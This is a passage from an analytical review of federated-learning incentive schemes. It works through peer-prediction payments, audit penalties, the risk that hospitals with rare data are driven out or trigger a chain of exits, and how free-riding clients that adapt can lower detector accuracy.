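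In the simplest case there are two equally common labels. If honest clients are wrong with probability $\alpha$, and a share $\lambda$ of clients report the opposite of what their models predict, an honest client's average payment is

$$(1 - 2\lambda)\left[\tfrac{1}{2} - 2\alpha(1-\alpha)\right]$$

With an error rate of 10% and no dishonest clients, the payment is 0.32. It falls to 0.19 if 20% of the clients are dishonest and to −0.06 if 60% are. The method needs an honest majority because it has no way to check which side is right.

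It also assumes that two clients are more likely than chance to give the same label and less likely than chance to give different ones, and that their errors are independent once the true label is known. The second assumption is doubtful when two hospitals follow the same mistaken guideline, since they would agree on the wrong answer and both get paid.

Another version of the rule needs no shared inputs. It compares clients' updates by whether each parameter went up or down, so it would not work under ordinary secure aggregation. In a test with language models in four subject areas, honest clients earned between 0.21 and 0.45. Clients that sent zeros or random numbers earned close to zero, and those that reversed their updates lost between 0.37 and 0.46.

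A client that sent honest values for three quarters of its parameters and random values for the rest earned about half the full reward, and clients that sent outdated updates also earned part of it. Fully honest clients always earned the most, but an operator would still have to set payments high enough to cover the cost of training.

All the language-model tests used IID data. On handwritten digits, the condition on agreement held for every pair of clients even at an alpha of 0.1, although the honest payment fell to 0.039. On news articles, the paper reports that the condition held for every pair at alphas of 0.5 and above. The method also ran in a circuit-board inspection project with five clients and 672 images, where it paid a client with low-quality data less than the others.

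### Could penalties drive away honest clients with rare data?

Paying clients for agreement works against a client that knows something the others don't. Suppose a children's hospital labels a rare condition correctly 90% of the time and the other hospitals do so 40% of the time. With two equally common labels, they agree on 0.9 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 0.6 = 42% of these cases, less than the 50% expected by chance. The children's hospital loses 0.08 per case because its labels are more accurate than the others'. Two clients with no classes in common also earn nothing from each other, a related limit that the paper acknowledges.

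Penalties can have the same effect if a detector flags unusual clients more often. Suppose skipping the training saves a hospital €10,000. The operator audits a fifth of the hospitals, and an audit flags 50% of free-riders and 10% of ordinary honest hospitals. The penalty must then exceed €125,000 for honest training to pay better than free-riding. At that level, an ordinary honest hospital can expect to lose €2,500 to false alarms. If audits flag 30% of honest hospitals with rare patients, each of those can expect to lose €7,500. If the model is worth €5,000 more to each hospital than its training costs, the ordinary hospital still gains by staying, but the unusual one would do better to leave than to train honestly.

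When one client leaves, others may follow. Kim and colleagues describe a "domino exit", in which each departure makes the federation less valuable to those who remain. Suppose the children's hospital is in a federation with four others, which stay only if at least five, four, three and two hospitals, respectively, took part in the previous round. The federation is stable with all five present, but once the children's hospital leaves, the others drop out one per round until none are left.

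The evidence that this happens is indirect. *Welfare and Fairness Dynamics in Federated Learning* (2023) argues that clients with high costs and low rewards will hold back data, and the simulation by Kim and colleagues shows participation falling as hidden tests are given more weight. But the simulation includes no clients with rare data, so it cannot show whether they would leave first. Kim and colleagues warn that badly set penalties can deter honest participants, and they recommend letting clients appeal and correct problems.

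Another option is to give each client a model whose quality matches its contribution. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* describes this as especially relevant when participants compete. The approach would discourage free-riding without fines. But if the contribution score undervalues rare data, the children's hospital would get a worse model for its patients and have even less reason to stay.

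### Detection rates when clients react

A client that knows how a test works can adapt to it. Some experiments allow for this, including the one in which Dou and colleagues' attacker knew the server's rule. But many published detection rates were measured on clients whose behaviour was fixed in advance. In the main tests of Nakamura's method, the free-riders all stopped training in the third round and never responded to the new detector. *Data-Free Contribution Estimation in Federated Learning using Gradient von Neumann Entropy* (2026) reports high accuracy in the middle and later stages of training, with one free-rider among five clients in every experiment. Even in the paper by Kim and colleagues, which is about strategic behaviour, honest and gaming clients follow fixed strategies.

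A detector's results can change considerably even if only some free-riders adapt to it. Suppose a detector is tested on 20 free-riders and 80 honest clients, and flags 19 of the free-riders and eight of the honest clients. In real use, half of the free-riders adapt until the detector flags them no more often than honest clients. The detection rate falls from 95% to about 53%. The detector still flags eight honest clients, who now make up 43% of flagged clients, up from 30%.

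Monitoring can also work without catching anyone, by persuading free-riders to start training. The number of detections would then fall, but it would also fall if free-riders learned to pass the audits without training. An operator could try to tell which happened by testing the global model on fresh hidden data before and after the audits begin, since real training should improve the model.
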